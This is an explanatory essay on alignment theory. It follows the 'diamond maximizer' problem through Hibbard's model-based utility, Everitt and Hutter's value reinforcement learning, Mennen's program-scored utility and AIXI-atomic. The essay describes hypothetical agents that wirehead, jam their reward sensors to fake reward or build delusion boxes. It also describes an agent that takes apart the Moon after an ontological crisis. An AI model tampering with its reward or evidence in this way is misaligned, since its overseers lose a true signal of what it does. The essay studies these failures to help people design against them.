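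A model trained only to predict observations need not represent a diamond that no future observation could reveal. For example, the agent might send a probe to turn a distant planet into diamond, lose contact with it forever, and have nothing in its model that corresponds to that diamond.

### The limits Hibbard states

Hibbard presents the two examples as a demonstration and does not prove that any broad class of agents will avoid self-deception. The argument is also weaker in a deterministic world. If the rule for s never failed, the agent could calculate r forever after training. Turning on the box would then neither help nor hurt the agent, so it would be indifferent. Hibbard replies that our universe is fundamentally random, so an agent in it always has more to observe.

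A wrong model produces a wrong score. Hibbard (2013) responds to this problem in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, arguing that an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways first, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. The book adds that the agent should recompute its utility function as its model improves. But an agent that maximizes the current function might see a reason to prevent the update.

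The most important limit for diamonds is that the programmer writes the phrase in the goal before the agent has learned anything, so some procedure must later match that phrase to a part of the model. Hibbard suggests that such specifications could include text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. For example, a name, address and photographs might specify a person. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work, but does not give a matching procedure.

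Even in the tiny worlds, a description can match more than one variable. The second world has two hidden variables that count the steps in each block, so "the environment variable that is not observed" would match both.

In the first world, a model that stored the opposite of r would predict equally well, but an agent scored on that variable would guess wrong every time. The agent avoids this only because storing the opposite takes a slightly longer program. *Reward Tampering Problems* gives a similar example in which one model records 90 percent confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another records it as (0.1, 0.9). A scoring rule written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if applied to the second.

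### Trying to match "diamond"

Suppose the agent has learned a network with billions of variables that predicts the readings from its camera, microscope and X-ray instrument. Before seeing this network, the programmer must write a rule that finds the variables representing carbon atoms. The variables in a learned model have no names, so the rule cannot search for the word "carbon".

A network records which variables depend on which. Yudkowsky points out in *ontology identification* that this lets a goal refer to the causes of pictures of diamonds, which is impossible with an arbitrary program. The rule could detect such a picture and trace its pixels back through the network. But the pixels depend on the lamp, the lens and the voltage in the sensor as well as on the diamond, and sometimes on a photograph and the printer that made it. The rule has to single out one of these causes, and the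 programmer cannot write it to single out the diamond without already having a way to identify diamonds.

Yudkowsky also suggests looking for things bound to four similar things. Silicon fits this description, since each atom in a silicon crystal is bonded to four others, arranged as in diamond. The programmer could add that the nucleus must have six protons, but the rule would then have to find protons among the unnamed variables. It would also have to distinguish bonds from other relations, because most pixels in the camera's sensor are next to four similar pixels and the network does not label which relations are bonds.

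A rule that combined several clues would do better. It could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, has four similar neighbours, scratches glass and burns to carbon dioxide. If the network happened to have one variable for each atom, this rule might well find the right variables. But a network can also predict the camera's images by simulating another program that simulates the world. Its variables would then represent the memory cells of an imaginary computer, and no cell would have four carbon neighbours.

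The attempt stops here because the programmer has no general way to recognize the properties of diamond in a model whose form is unknown, although they can list as many of those properties as a chemist knows.

Engineers often avoid the problem by choosing a fixed vocabulary in advance. In the robot planner described in *OntoPlan* (2026), the world model and the planner share one list of object types and relations, so a goal always refers to something in the model. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a system that learns how an unfamiliar environment works and writes its model, including object types and possible goals, partly in ordinary language and partly in Python. A person could search such a model for "diamond". Neither approach covers a model that the agent may write in any form, which Hibbard's matching step would have to handle.

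### Learning the goal from rewards

If programmers cannot write the matching rule, perhaps the agent can learn it from feedback. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, explains why this is risky by distinguishing two problems of wireheading, which means gaining control of one's own reward or evidence instead of doing the task. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) describes the easy problem, in which an agent such as AIXI predicts its future reward and so has reason to seize whatever supplies that reward. The solution is to judge future plans with the current utility function, as Hibbard's agent does, instead of predicting what the reward system will output.

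The hard problem arises when the utility function depends on what people want. The program then needs a definition of how much people like a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever that definition measures.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tackle a problem of this kind by treating reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. Their agent has one set of beliefs, B, about which state s an action a will lead to and which reward r it will then receive. It has another set, C, about which utility function u is the true one. The value of an action is:

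V(a) = the sum, over all s, r and u, of B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

With this alone, the agent still maximizes expected reward, because after a reward of r, the only candidates left are those that give the state a value of exactly r.

Everitt and Hutter's chess example shows what goes wrong. The agent gives probability 2/3 to the true utility function, which assigns −1 to losing, and 1/3 to a false one, which assigns +1 to losing. The agent can lose on purpose and jam its reward sensor at 1. Only the false function fits a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent would become certain that losing had always been the goal. It therefore values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for a neutral position under either function.

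Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent to actions after which B and C give every reward the same probability. If the agent loses with a jammed sensor, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, but C gives it only 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, but is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this restriction the value of an action reduces to:

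V(a) = the sum, over all s and u, of B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

The reward has dropped out of the calculation, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. In a simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, an ordinary reward agent always chose a state with a fake reward of 3, the maximum. The restricted agent chose only from permitted states, and under most settings none of these had a fake reward.

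The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensor is honest. In the simulation, the program made them agree by using two states known to be honest. Everitt and Hutter list ontology identification among the unsolved problems. Each candidate is a function of the agent's own representation of the world, so one candidate must already count the diamonds in that representation.

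Another candidate, much like Cohen's proximal model, could return the number that arrives at the reward sensor. No observed reward could contradict it, and an agent that came to favour it would have reason to jam the sensor. Everitt and Hutter can rule out such candidates by allowing only functions that ignore the state of the sensor. But to do that in a learned model, the programmer has to know which part of the model represents the sensor.

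### Learning the goal from labelled examples

Demski considers another way to learn the matching rule. The agent builds its model only to predict well. People label examples of the goal, and a separate program learns which states of the model fit the labels. For diamonds, the examples could include photographs and fake stones labelled "not diamond". The program might then reject a new kind of fake because the model contains no diamond there. If the model later changes, the program can relearn the rule from the same examples.

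But the rule "situations that people recorded and labelled as diamond" always fits the labels at least as well as the correct rule. If the labellers examine 10,000 stones and mistake ten pieces of moissanite for diamond, the correct rule disagrees with ten labels and the rival rule with none. A new diamond is worth nothing under the rival rule, since nobody has recorded and labelled it. More examples would not help, because the rival rule would fit those too.

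A preference for short rules might help. Listing ten exceptions among 10,000 stones takes about 111 bits, so the correct rule with its exceptions would be preferred if the rival rule were more than 111 bits longer than the correct rule alone. Nobody can say in advance whether the rival would be that much longer, because that depends on how the learned model represents stones and labellers.

Demski suggests also asking people about invented cases, including imaginary worlds in which nobody labels anything. A diamond in such a world would count under the correct rule but not under the rival rule. The agent would then have to describe states of its own model in terms people understand, which Demski considers a large problem in itself.

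## Scoring every possible program for the world

Hibbard's programmer has to find diamond in a model that does not exist yet. A more ambitious plan is to define how much diamond every possible model contains before the agent starts. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that pass through internal states as they run, so a programmer could keep AIXI's whole list and give each program a diamond count based on those states. The agent's goal would then already apply to whichever program it came to favour.

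### Moving the score inside the sum

*Universal agents and utility functions*, a 2012 post by Anja Heinisch on the forum LessWrong, took a step in this direction by replacing AIXI's rewards with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations. Such a function can do everything rewards can, since it can add up the rewards in the history. But the programmer must write it in full before the agent starts. Heinisch admits that the words "we can just define" hide the hard question of how to recognize and describe the patterns in the universe that we value.

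Later that year Alex Mennen, another contributor to the forum, objected that such a function still depends only on what the agent does and sees. Mennen proposed scoring programs instead. A world's program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens in that world, including what the agent never observes.

AIXI's rule has no obvious place for such a score, because it works with the probabilities of observations and never refers to a single program. But those probabilities come from M(h), which is a sum over programs. Mennen wrote the sum out and put the score inside it:

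V(π) = the sum, over all programs q consistent with h, of w(q) × U(q, π)

Here π is a policy, which specifies an action after every possible series of observations. The weight w(q) is q's share of the total, 2^(−|q|)/M(h). For a diamond maximizer, U(q, π) is the amount of diamond in the world that q computes when the agent follows π. The agent finds the policy with the highest V and takes the next action that policy specifies.

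### A vault that nobody can open

Suppose only two programs are consistent with the history, one of 10 digits and one of 12, and they predict the same observations whatever the agent does. A sealed vault contains 100 diamonds in the 10-digit program's world and none in the 12-digit program's world. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the expected number of diamonds is 80.

Now the agent can make 50 diamonds on its workbench by lighting a furnace whose waste heat would burn anything in the vault. Its instruments could not detect any trace of the damage. An agent that scores camera images would light the furnace. Mennen's agent would leave it off, because it would lose 80 diamonds on average to gain 50. Like Hibbard's agent, it would gain nothing by hanging a photograph in front of the camera.

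Hibbard's agent would also protect the vault, but it would adopt only the 10-digit program and count 100 diamonds. If the furnace could make 90 diamonds, Hibbard's agent would still refuse, but Mennen's would accept.

The weights will never change, because no observation can tell the two programs apart. The figure of 80 therefore depends entirely on the programs' lengths, which depend on the programming language. In a language that made the 12-digit program two digits shorter than its rival, the expected number would be 20, and the agent would light the furnace to make its 50. Evidence does not correct a utility the way it corrects predictions. A reader commenting on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, an essay about a similar proposal, points out that the choice of language does little harm in ordinary prediction, because it can cause only a limited number of errors before the evidence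 corrects them.

This is a weakness, but no agent could find out what is in the vault, so a wrong guess is only bad luck.

### The same goal as a function of histories

Because AIXI treats its hypotheses as black boxes, Yudkowsky concludes in *ontology identification* that we can only get it to maximize "direct functions of its sensory input", not facts about the outside world. Mennen's formula depends on what is inside each hypothesis, which suggests that this conclusion is too strong for agents that otherwise work like AIXI.

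A short lemma that Heinisch published in 2013 makes the point sharper. It states that a family of utility functions, one for each program, has exactly the same expressive power as a single utility function over histories. One direction is trivial, since a programmer who has a function over histories can assign it to every program. For the other direction, let U_q(h) be the score that program q's own function gives to a complete history h. Then define:

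U(h) = the sum, over all programs q consistent with h, of w(q) × U_q(h)

An agent that maximizes this single function always chooses the same actions as one that scores each program separately. If the vault in the example had a door the agent could open, the scores would be as follows.

| What the agent does and sees | 10-digit program | 12-digit program | Score of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
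| Leaves the door shut | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Opens it and sees diamonds | 100 | Ruled out | 100 |
| Opens it and sees an empty vault | Ruled out | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves it shut and hangs up a photograph of diamonds | 100 | 0 | 80 |

The last column depends only on actions and observations, yet an agent that maximizes it cares about the diamonds, not the picture. Yudkowsky's statement is right about functions that detect diamonds in an image, but wrong if it means that no function of actions and observations could make an agent pursue diamonds. The lemma gives a formula for such a function, which the previous attempts did not, but using it requires already having the diamond count for each program.

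The two forms differ in how well an ordinary computer could approximate them, though this does not matter on a hypercomputer. An ordinary computer can approach M(h) from below by running more programs for longer and adding each one's weight when it proves consistent with the history, so the estimate never falls. But the single function over histories requires dividing by M(h), and the ratio of two rising estimates can rise or fall. Heinisch tentatively preferred separate functions for this reason.

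Heinisch also argued that an agent with a "well-specified" utility function would not build a delusion box. The proof assumes the designers have already identified every program in which a certain action builds a box and scored those cases zero. Suppose the action builds a delusion box with probability 0.9 and a press that makes 1,000 diamonds with probability 0.1. The action is then worth 100 diamonds, all from the press. This value is correct, but the designers did the difficult part by identifying the boxes. A true diamond count would make this step unnecessary, since a box that only changes images adds no diamonds to any program's world.

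### Which scores give the agent a best plan

Some utility functions leave the agent with no best policy, and others have no defined expected value. Peter de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, found that agents whose hypotheses include all computable functions have the second problem if utility is unbounded. Mennen later avoided it by assuming that utility has an upper limit.

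A slightly longer program can produce vastly more diamonds. Twenty extra binary digits divide a program's weight by about a million, but they can be enough to change 10^10 diamonds into 10^(10^10). As the agent includes longer programs, their contributions to the average can therefore grow instead of shrinking. Stopping the count at a distant date does not help, because a program can put any number of diamonds into the first second. Heinisch noted that if an agent has finitely many possible observations and a fixed number of steps, its average utility is always finite, even if its utility function has no upper limit. This holds for a utility function over histories, because there are only finitely many of them, but not for scores assigned to programs, because infinitely many programs are consistent with even one history.

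A programmer can fix this by replacing the amount of diamond D with D/(D + K), where K is an enormous constant. No world then scores more than 1. For amounts much smaller than K, doubling the diamond very nearly doubles the score. However, an agent already sure of 9K has a score of 0.9 and would rather protect it than gamble on making far more.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Hutter (2025), gives the most general treatment of such agents and lists Mennen's proposal among the earlier suggestions. It allows any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of a history fixes its score to within any margin, so events in the very distant future hardly matter. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an agent with such a utility function always has an optimal policy.

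If the score isn't continuous, there may be no optimal policy. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can press a button once and receives 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, from 0.5 at step 2 to 0.99 at step 100, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. A diamond maximizer could get stuck in the same way if it always gained by improving its factory for another year before making any diamonds. A score that depends only on the history up to some fixed date is continuous, so the cut-off already needed to define diamond also solves this problem.

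Wyeth and Hutter also deal with a gap in AIXI's probabilities. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of all possible next observations may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, researchers often interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this and suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next, which an agent could do by assuming the worst.

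Consider an agent that has made 60 diamonds. Programs with a total weight of 0.7 predict that it will end up with 100, programs with a weight of 0.2 predict that a fire will leave it with none, and programs with a weight of 0.1 stop. If stopping means the agent's death, the programmer has to decide how many diamonds to count afterward. If the 60 diamonds remain, the expected number is 70 + 0 + 6, or 76. If the agent assumes the worst possible continuation, in which none remain, the expected number is 70. For ordinary rewards that can be zero but never negative, assuming the worst gives the same result as the usual calculation for AIXI, because the worst that can happen is no further reward.

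A technical advantage of the pessimistic rule is that if an ordinary computer can approach the utility function and the agent's probabilities from below, it can also approach the value of the best policy from below. This may fail if stopping means death. Even under the pessimistic rule, the theorem need not apply to a diamond score converted into a function over histories, because the conversion divides by M(h).

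Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether pessimism is justified and whether there is a better way to fill the gap. They also plan to study utility functions that are even harder to compute. They do not give a utility function for any particular goal. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post introducing the paper, Wyeth doubts that a safe and useful one is easy to write down, and says the paper does not address that problem directly.

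### Reading a diamond count from a program

The counts of 100 and 0 in the vault example were assumptions. Mennen's formula requires the programmer to supply a rule that takes any possible program and returns the amount of diamond in its world.

Mathematically, a suitable function exists. Each possible function corresponds to one way of filling in an infinite table with a number for every combination of a program and a policy, so one of them has the right number wherever there is a right number. Knowing this is no more useful than knowing that some sequence of commands would produce the most diamond, because the programmer needs a finite rule that generates the rows.

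One program might store a list of atoms and their positions on its Turing machine's tape. Another might store the strength of a quantum field at each point in space, and a third might compress its data so thoroughly that no part of the tape corresponds to any single atom. A rule for finding diamond in lists of atoms would find none in the other two programs, even if all three described the same jewellery shop. An agent with this rule could become almost certain that one of the other programs was correct, and would then assign no value to the diamonds around it.

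In a stranger case that Yudkowsky gives, a program might predict the agent's observations very well by simulating a large universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves, and then getting that civilization to predict them. To find out how much diamond is in the agent's surroundings, the rule would have to decode the simulated universe, locate the civilization, interpret its thoughts and find an idea resembling diamond among them. Even then, the rule would get the amount only if the civilization had already worked it out.

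It is unclear which diamonds the rule should count. If the program is literally the world, the rule should count the diamonds in the civilization's universe, but if the program is only a way of predicting a different world, it should count the diamonds the civilization is thinking about. The program itself doesn't determine which description is right. The choice affects the agent's behavior, because its actions are part of the program's input and can influence the civilization. An agent that counted the diamonds in the civilization's universe might try to send the civilization messages that would lead it to make more.

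### Whether unlimited computing power helps

Some questions are hard only because the calculation is long. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from the opening position. A programmer can write a short program that checks every possible game, and a hypercomputer would finish running it. The programmer doesn't need to understand chess strategy, because the rules define a win.

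A hypercomputer can run an arbitrary program for as long as necessary and record every symbol on the tape at every step. To count the diamonds in the program, it also needs a rule for which patterns in this record are diamonds, and more computing power does not provide one.

A hypercomputer also can't search for the right rule for counting diamonds without a way to recognize it. A program can open an encrypted file by trying every key because the right key produces readable text. A hypercomputer could try every possible counting rule just as easily, but all of them produce numbers, and the correct numbers look no different from the others.

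The programmer could supply a test by writing a thousand sample worlds with known amounts of diamond and having the hypercomputer find the shortest rule that gives the correct amount for every sample. The rule might work for programs that resemble the samples. But if every sample stores its atoms in a list, the rule may work only on programs that store atoms that way. The programmer can add samples based on quantum fields, but not on physics that nobody has discovered.

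### When the true world is not on the list

Even a perfect counting rule needs a program that describes the world correctly. A commenter on Heinisch's 2013 post accepted that scoring every program would work if the agent ran on a hypercomputer and an ordinary Turing machine could simulate the rest of the world. AIXI's list of programs would then include one that describes the true world. If the world is at least as complex as the agent, the list may not include such a program, and the agent would then apply its rule only to approximations. It would favor these approximations because they predict its observations well, but they could still contain the wrong amount of diamond.

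For example, the world might contain a second hypercomputer that controls a row of numbered vaults. It fills vault number n with diamonds if the nth Turing machine never stops, and leaves it empty otherwise. No Turing machine can work out the contents of every vault. As long as the vaults look alike from outside, the agent can predict its observations perfectly with a short program in which they are all empty. It might then destroy the whole row to make a single diamond, because it counted the diamonds in that program correctly but the program was wrong about the vaults.

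If the agent opened the first thousand vaults and found half of them full, it would turn to programs that fill about half the row in some pattern, and their totals might be close to the truth. This works when a small error in the hypothesis causes only a small error in the score. But the commenter argued that assuming this skips the difficult part of the problem, because nothing guarantees it for an arbitrary utility function.

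If our physics is computable, the objection matters little for the easier version of the diamond problem, because the sealed hypercomputer can include the true program on its list. It matters more for AIXI-tl, which leaves out any program that is too long or too slow.

### Counting gliders in any universe

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, which dates from early 2015 or before, makes a serious attempt to write a rule for all universes. The goal is to maximize gliders in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. A glider is a small pattern that moves across the grid. The agent should look for the Game of Life wherever it occurs, for instance on somebody's laptop, and make gliders there.

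The essay represents each universe as an endless string of zeros and ones. A fixed translation turns every string into a history of the grid, and that history may break the rules of the game. The score is the number of gliders among the cells that obey the rules, with later gliders counting for less, minus a penalty for cells that break them.

Most descriptions of our universe would look like noise after this translation. But the agent considers the output of every program, including programs that simulate our physics, then read the cells of the game from the laptop's memory and print them in the expected format. If the part that reads the memory is short, such a program has significant weight. This gives the agent a reason to put gliders on the laptop without the programmer having to explain how to find a game inside a physical computer.

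One reader argued that if the translation has to pick out gliders in physics, defining it is most of the work. The same reader suggested a translation that produces gliders only in universes with some silly property, which the agent would then in effect pursue. The essay's author replied that the translation matters no more than the choice of universal Turing machine, and that a translation that made the agent behave foolishly would have to be about as complicated as a Turing machine with the same effect. This limits the damage from a reasonable translation, but the programmer still has to choose one.

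The rule is at least definite, unlike Mennen's formula for diamonds. It suits gliders because a glider is only a pattern, so a glider on a laptop is as real as any other. A diamond, however, has to be made of carbon. If the programmer replaced the Game of Life with the physics of atoms, programs that read simulated atoms from a computer's memory would count the same as programs that read real ones. The essay accepts a similar result for human values, where the agent would care about computer emulations of brains as well as biological people. But a diamond maximizer built this way could fill the universe with computers that simulate diamonds. The programmer would also have to write down the physics of carbon before the agent made any observations.

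## Fixing the physics before the agent is switched on

If every hypothesis describes the world in the same format, one counting rule can work for all of them. The programmer can ensure this by limiting the agent's hypotheses to simulated universes that obey a chosen physics, instead of allowing arbitrary programs. Yudkowsky examines this design in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, which separates two things the programmer may not know. The first is how the agent's model represents diamond, which stopped the previous attempts. The second is what diamond is ultimately made of, since protons consist of quarks and quarks might consist of something else. Fixing the format solves the first problem but makes the agent depend on the programmer's physics being right.

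### AIXI-atomic

Imagine programmers in 1900 who know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent, which Yudkowsky calls AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of classical atoms, which have no internal parts. The simulation stores each atom as a number for its element, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6, so an atom inside a diamond is a 6 followed by a list of exactly four other 6s. In outline, the program is:

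```
universes = all simulated universes of classical atoms
            that contain one sealed hypercomputer
weight(u) = 2^(-length of the description of u)

diamond(u, plan):
    simulate u up to a fixed date, with the agent following plan
    total = 0
    at each tick of the simulation:
        for each object of type 6:
            if it is bound to exactly four others, all of type 6:
                total = total + 1
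    return total

at each step:
    discard every u that predicted the wrong camera data
    find the plan with the highest sum of weight(u) * diamond(u, plan)
    take the first action in that plan
```

Yudkowsky suggests limiting the simulated universes to 10^100 particles and a width of 10^50 light-years. With these limits and a fixed final date, no universe can contain an unlimited amount of diamond, so the sum cannot grow without bound, whereas it could with arbitrary programs.

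The outline assumes away several problems. A list of atoms does not show where the agent is, so Yudkowsky assumes that each universe contains a single hypercomputer, which marks the agent's location. The agent also needs a bridging law, a rule that converts events in the simulation into digits from the camera. The programmers supply a simple one that translates the simulated light striking the camera into an image. Classical physics also gets some everyday facts wrong. For example, it implies that a hot object gives off unlimited energy as ultraviolet light. Yudkowsky therefore supposes that the programmers have patched the rules to reproduce everything they had observed by 1900.

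Given all this, the program would be a diamond maximizer in a universe that really consisted of classical atoms.

### Running it in our universe

Our universe has nuclei and quantum physics, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes it directly. This might not matter at first. As long as the agent sees only what the patched rules can explain, the type-6 objects in its best hypotheses correspond to real carbon atoms, and it makes real diamonds.

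Then the agent fires alpha particles at gold foil, as physicists did in 1909, and some bounce back in a pattern that reveals the atomic nucleus, which the simulated atoms lack. A classical universe can still match the results if its atoms happen to start in exactly the right positions, but describing those positions takes extra digits for every reading. It can also match them if it contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. Describing the computer takes many digits, but that number doesn't grow with each reading.

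Suppose the computer takes a million digits to describe, and explaining the readings by coincidence takes 20 more digits per reading than explaining them by the computer. Coincidence is the shorter explanation for the first 50,000 readings, which a camera taking 30 images a second would collect in about half an hour. After another 50 readings, the computer is the shorter explanation by 1,000 digits, and its universe has about 10^301 times the weight.

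Yudkowsky says only that the giant computer will "probably" be the simplest surviving hypothesis. The limit on particles is one reason for caution. A direct simulation of n two-state quantum particles stores 2^n numbers, so a computer of 10^100 atoms, storing one number per atom, could handle only about 330 particles. But slower methods use far less memory, and the computer only has to produce the right camera images, not every detail of our universe.

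The agent now believes that everything it sees comes from the giant computer. A real diamond in front of the camera corresponds to a pattern in the computer's memory, which the rule does not count as diamond. The rule counts only the diamonds in the outer universe, where the computer is, so the agent will choose actions it expects to lead to more diamond there.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that it is not obvious what those actions would be. They depend on details of the imaginary computer. If the computer stored each 1 as a carbon atom bonded to four others, and each 0 as a carbon atom with one of those bonds broken, the agent would try to fill the computer's memory with 1s. In our universe, that might mean arranging matter in a pattern that has nothing to do with carbon.

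It would look to the programmers as if a reliable diamond-making machine had changed its behaviour after a physics experiment. They would find no damage to the program, and its predictions would be more accurate than before, because the imaginary computer simulates the correct physics.

### Zero probability and constant utility

If the programmers try to fix this by adding quantum universes to the list but leave the utility function unchanged, it will count no type-6 objects in those universes and give them all the same score, whatever the agent does. Yudkowsky points out that the agent will then behave exactly as if it gave quantum universes zero probability.

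To see why, write P(u) for the probability of universe u, U(u, a) for the diamond in it if the agent takes action a, and c for the constant score of the quantum universes. The value of an action is:

V(a) = (the sum of P(u) × U(u, a) over the atomic universes) + c × (the total probability of the quantum universes)

The second term is the same for every action, so it never changes which action is best. If quantum universes have a total probability of 0.99 and c is 500, they add 495 to the value of every action. Suppose one action would lead to 10 diamonds in the atomic universes and another to 20. Their values are 495.1 and 495.2, so the agent takes the second. If quantum universes had zero probability, the values would be 10 and 20, and the agent would make the same choice.

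An agent can therefore have correct beliefs about physics and still act as if it believed in the giant computer. Teaching it more physics would not help unless the programmers also gave it a way to count diamonds in the new universes.

### One chance in a trillion

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a similar failure. Programmers write a tool that finds the atoms in an agent's first model of the world, but the agent later adopts a nuclear model in which the tool finds none. The agent is then indifferent between all outcomes under its main hypothesis, so it acts on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon is "hiding somewhere".

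Suppose the agent is almost certain that all carbon consists of protons, neutrons and electrons, so none of it counts. It assigns a probability of 10^−12 to the Moon containing a hidden vein of fundamental carbon, enough for a million tonnes of diamond. It has time either to turn a million tonnes of carbon from Earth's coal into diamond or to take the Moon apart.

| Plan | Score if no fundamental carbon exists | Score if the Moon contains some | Expected score |
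|---|---|---|---|
| Turn coal into diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the Moon apart | 0 | 1,000,000 tonnes | 1 gram |

The agent takes the Moon apart, and it would do so even if the probability were 10^−100, because any chance of carbon is better than none. If it also gave a probability of 10^−15 to an equal vein inside Mars, and could reach only one of the two, it would choose the Moon as confidently as if the odds were a thousand to one that the Moon held carbon.

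The improbable universe determines the agent's choice only because the agent has no reason to prefer any action in the probable one. This differs from the common worry that a tiny probability of an enormous payoff could dominate an agent's decisions, since the payoff here is no larger than the amount of diamond the agent could make from coal. If the counting rule gave ordinary diamond even a billionth of its proper value, the diamond the agent could make from the coal would count as a kilogram, and the agent would leave the Moon alone.

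An agent whose main hypothesis gives it nothing to do may still act. In *AI ontology crises*, a 2011 post listed on LessWrong's *ontological crisis* page, Stuart Armstrong suggested, roughly, that an AI would stop if it could not influence its utility at all. Paul Christiano commented that such an AI was very unlikely to be inactive. It could act for the sake of improbable worlds where its utility is easier to influence, or gather resources to find out whether it can influence it. Armstrong replied that he meant a case where influence is impossible, not just difficult. But an agent that considers a wide range of universes will probably find at least one where its actions make a difference.

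### An agent that never changes its ontology

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent adopts a new model of the world in which its old goal may not be well defined. AIXI-atomic never has such a crisis. In the same discussion, Christiano noted that an agent whose hypotheses and utility function both use one ontology can never abandon that ontology. It will either become more and more confused or, if its hypotheses are flexible enough, build a model of its observations within that ontology. The utility function still applies unchanged, but may no longer correspond to reality in the way its designers intended.

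The giant computer is a model built out of old materials. If the limits on size were too strict for any such computer to fit, the agent would eventually discard every universe. Every plan would then score zero, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, dismisses an agent with a fixed ontology as "not a very powerful agent" and sets out to translate goals from one model to another instead. That is fair for an ordinary machine, which would struggle to treat every experiment as the output of a computer made of classical atoms. On a hypercomputer, a fixed ontology need not make the agent any worse at predicting or planning. It could be extremely capable and still pursue the wrong thing.

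Christiano also thought it unlikely that designers would write an AI's hypotheses and utility function in the same ontology. If he is right, AIXI-atomic is a poor forecast of how people will build AI, but the design still doesn't solve the diamond problem.

### Using today's physics

The programmers of 1900 had the wrong physics, and a modern programmer could use quantum physics instead. Yudkowsky accepts that an agent built this way might avoid AIXI-atomic's failure. But people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and further discoveries could change what we think the world is made of. Yudkowsky wants a design that does not depend on knowing the final physics, or at least one whose designers say clearly that it does.

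Until recently, the reply that we know the right physics had a more basic problem. The Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and all the forces between them except gravity, had lacked a complete definition since its inception, according to *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026). Physicists could calculate a great deal with it, but a programmer needs exact rules. The usual way to get them is to replace continuous space and time with a lattice, a grid of points. But the Standard Model treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, which is very hard to reproduce on a grid.

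The same paper presents a lattice definition that covers the Standard Model. Witten (2026), in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, credits Craig with finally overcoming the difficulties. *Simulating a chiral gauge theory* (November 2026) still describes the Standard Model as a theory that we do not know how to simulate. Simulation matters less here because a hypercomputer needs only a definition, however slow the calculation. One detail of the theory's structure could still take any of four forms, but the agent could include all four among its hypotheses.

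The programmer would then have to write a new counting rule, since a grid of quantum fields has no entries labelled 6. The rule would have to find protons among the fields, pick out groups of six in one nucleus, and decide when two atoms are bonded. De Blanc warns that atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum description, and philosophers of chemistry examine how the chemical bond relates to quantum mechanics, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry*. Writing the rule is a hard physics problem, but unlike finding diamond in an arbitrary program, it isn't hopeless, because the programmer knows the format of the hypotheses and can choose any precise rule that gives sensible answers for ordinary diamonds.

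An agent limited to the Standard Model could not directly explain why a dropped stone falls, because the theory leaves out gravity. Its best hypothesis might again be that a giant computer, this time made of quarks and electrons, is simulating a world where things fall. The programmer could add gravity to the rules, just as the programmers of 1900 corrected theirs, but could only make such corrections for phenomena that someone has already observed.

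Perhaps no finite program can state the true laws of physics exactly. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) argues that current evidence does not rule out a physics that needs infinitely many terms at the smallest distances.

There is good reason to expect a modern version to last longer than AIXI-atomic, because diamonds do not depend on such distances. If new physics appeared only in a few rare measurements, the agent could treat each one as bad luck, with a penalty of a few digits, and go on making diamonds. With 20 digits per surprise and a million-digit computer, it would take 50,000 surprises for the agent to abandon that explanation. But an agent maximizing diamond has reason to investigate unknown physics, which might offer new sources of carbon or energy, and its instruments could record millions of surprises. The design works only if the programmers can rule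 out such discoveries in advance, and at present they cannot.

### Which carbon counts?

Even if the agent could swap the atoms in its model for nuclei, the old goal would leave some cases undecided. All carbon atoms are alike in AIXI-atomic's universes, while real carbon comes in isotopes, which have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. About 98.9 percent of natural carbon is carbon-12, with six neutrons, and nearly all the rest is carbon-13, with seven. Carbon-14, Yudkowsky's example, is radioactive and makes up only about one in a trillion carbon atoms in living things.

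Yudkowsky's definition counts them all, but the programmers of 1900 did not know about neutrons. They could have meant several things by "type 6", and each would lead to different behaviour:

- If all isotopes count, the agent can use carbon as it finds it.
- If only carbon-12 counts, an atom scores only when it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12. About 95 percent of the atoms inside a natural diamond pass, and the agent has reason to separate out the carbon-13.
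- If heavier atoms count for more in proportion to their mass, a carbon-13 atom is worth about 8 percent more than a carbon-12 atom, and the agent has reason to add neutrons to its diamonds.

Carbon-14 is less of a problem in practice. Half of it turns into nitrogen every 5,730 years, so an agent that adds up the time each atom spends in diamond would prefer the stable isotopes. Carbon-13 is as stable as carbon-12, so the agent's goal has to specify whether carbon-13 counts.

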